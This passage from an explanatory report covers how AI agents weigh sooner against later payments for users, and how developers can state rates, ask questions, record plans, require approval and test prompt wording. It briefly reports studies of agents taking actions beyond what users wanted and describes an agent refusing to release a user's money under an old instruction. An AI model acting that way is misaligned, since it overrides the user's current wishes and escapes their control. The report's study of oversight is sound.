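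Prompted patience had a more tangible effect on who got the profit, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experimental conditions produced. Buyers got 71 percent of the profit when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 40 percent when the factors were reversed. Both agents knew both factors, so some of this effect may come from agents pressing an opponent they knew to be impatient. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when the factors are secret.

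The best discount factor to put in the prompt was not always the principal's own. When the principal's economic factor was 0.9 per round, all nine models did best on average as sellers with a matching 0.9, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower factor. When the economic factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers with 0.9, which made them act more patiently than their principals. These comparisons pick the best of three settings after the results are known, so they probably overstate what a firm could gain by choosing a setting in advance.

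Even an economic discount factor of 0.9 per round describes a principal in a great hurry, such as a shop that is running out of stock. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the factor would be about 0.9999 even if each round took a full day. A developer who converted an ordinary user's discount rate into a factor per round would get an agent with almost no reason to settle quickly. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, with no significant change in efficiency. They recommend limiting the number of rounds, passing stalled negotiations to a person and using a final-offer procedure when a deal is urgent, all of which control delay directly, however patient the agent is.

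### Stating a rate or a deadline

The best-supported remedy for a mismatch is to put the user's discount rate in the prompt. Fish and colleagues did this with 15 models in their competence test, using annual rates from 1 to 20 percent. The models' accuracy ranged from 94 to 100 percent, and six, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored 100 after rounding. An inability to calculate therefore doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's high default rate for one month, and adding one sentence to the prompt can override that rate.

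Stating a numerical discount rate seems to work better than giving a general instruction. GPT-4o applied stated rates with 98 percent accuracy, but in the eight-row price list described earlier it became less patient when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. Fish and colleagues also put the rate next to each question, and an agent that read it three weeks and hundreds of messages ago might apply it less reliably.

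Users are more likely to know a deadline than a discount rate, and the investment test suggests that several frontier models can apply a deadline reliably. But a deadline only rules out payments that come too late. If the deadline is June 1 and two payments both arrive before then, the agent still needs a discount rate to choose between them.

A user could state a price for their time, because an agent can't work out what an hour in a waiting room is worth to them from a discount rate or a deadline. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) uses pairs of opposite user descriptions in shopping tasks, such as one user on a tight budget and another willing to pay more for a better product. Developers could use similar pairs to check that a stated preference about waiting moves an agent's choices in the right direction.

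### Asking the user

Users may not realize that they need to state their preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, including some about time, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also tended to expect GPT-4o to share their own preferences, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better.

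The three economists use a simple model to show why this leads people to delegate too much. The user's loss is the square of the gap between the agent's action and the one the user wants. Suppose the user underestimates the agent's general bias by half, and also expects the agent to share half of whatever is unusual about their own preferences. The gap they expect is then half the real one, so they expect only a quarter of the real loss. They may hand over a decision they would have done better to make themselves.

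Asking users for their discount rate is unlikely to help, since few people know it and, as Tannira and Bettencourt note, even researchers have trouble determining it. An agent can instead ask concrete questions, such as whether the user needs the money before June or is paying interest on a debt. Cedro and colleagues also suggest short follow-up questions but did not test them.

If an agent estimates a user's discount rate by asking about sums of money, the dates affect the answer, because a present-biased user wants more compensation for delaying a payment due today than for delaying one due next year. The agent will serve the user's long-run plans if it takes the rate from a question about next year, but their impulses if it asks about today. For a standing instruction, it makes sense for the agent to ask about two future dates and then tell the user what the answer implies for choices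 today.

Questions also take the user's time, so the agent should ask only when the answer could change the decision. It doesn't need to ask a user who earns 5 percent a year on savings and has no urgent need for cash whether to take $100 now or $105 in a month.

### Recording the plan and the reasons to change it

If an agent records only "wait for the $110", a later run of the agent can't tell whether waiting is still right. A better note for the two-date example might read: "Wait for $110 on April 30 instead of taking $100 on March 31. The user can earn 5 percent a year. Reconsider if the user needs the cash sooner, if the payer looks unreliable, or if the offer for March 31 rises above $109.54." The $109.54 is the value of the $110 on March 31 at the user's rate.

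The evidence for such notes is indirect. On the household tasks described earlier, agents did better with plans they could revise. A record without reasons or conditions could also make an agent stick to a mistake, as the small model in the latitude experiment stuck to the answers it could see. Including the reasons and conditions gives the agent something to check, though nobody appears to have tested this with choices about money.

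### Approval for early exits

Developers could also require the agent to get the user's approval before abandoning a plan to wait. Studies of agents that work with software and files suggest that approval is a weak safeguard when agents ask for it often.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let users write their own rules about which actions an agent could take freely and which needed permission. Agents still took 148 actions that went too far, and users had personally approved 133 of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what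 users want, because it may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

Approval works better when requests are rare and informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person. For early exits, the user could have the agent ask only when the cost exceeds a set amount, such as $20 at their stated rate. The request should show what the user would give up and whether the exit can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission requests in general.

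A present-biased user may approve an exit they wanted to avoid when they made the plan, because the request arrives just when the earlier payment becomes immediate. Paying out a day later might help for the same reason a front-end delay does, but only if money tomorrow doesn't feel like money now.

### Testing with reordered and reworded options

Several models mentioned earlier chose largely by the order of the options, and wording also affected the results of the waiting-room studies. When Cedro and colleagues rewrote the request in the first person, as if the user were asking directly, GPT-4o's price for an hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49, while DeepSeek V3's rose from €1.82 to €4.41. Translating the prompt into Dutch raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price from €11.09 to €29.99. In one case, changing a single space in the prompt made Gemini 2.0 Flash reject an offer it had accepted. In *AI Agents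 Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) also found that the presentation of a choice can influence agents that choose for users.

Developers can test for this cheaply. A run by He and colleagues with one wording needed about 47,000 answers per model and cost between $2.20 and $28.40. A developer could run a much smaller set after every model update, using the product's real prompt, both orders of the options, several wordings and each language its users speak. The prompt should include the user's stated rate, because the test checks whether that rate determines the cutoff. Developers also need a separate result for each version, since an average over three wordings would hide a case like Mistral's.

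### When keeping the plan does harm

An agent that never abandons a plan can do as much damage as one that always takes the immediate payment. Waiting for $110 instead of taking $100 now is a mistake if it means paying a late fee larger than the extra $10, or if the payer gets into financial trouble. For a short wait, at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the $110 is worth less than the $100 once the chance that it never arrives exceeds about 9 percent. An agent buying stock for a shop can lose far more by holding out for its target price while the shelves empty.

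Users may also change their minds, sometimes for reasons the agent can't see, so a plan should normally bind the agent but not the user. An agent that refuses to release a user's money because of an instruction from last month is putting the user's earlier wishes above their current ones. It should do this only if the user has asked for a commitment device. Even then, the user should define emergency exceptions in advance, because the agent may not be able to tell whether a request to break the plan comes from an impulse or an unpaid hospital bill.
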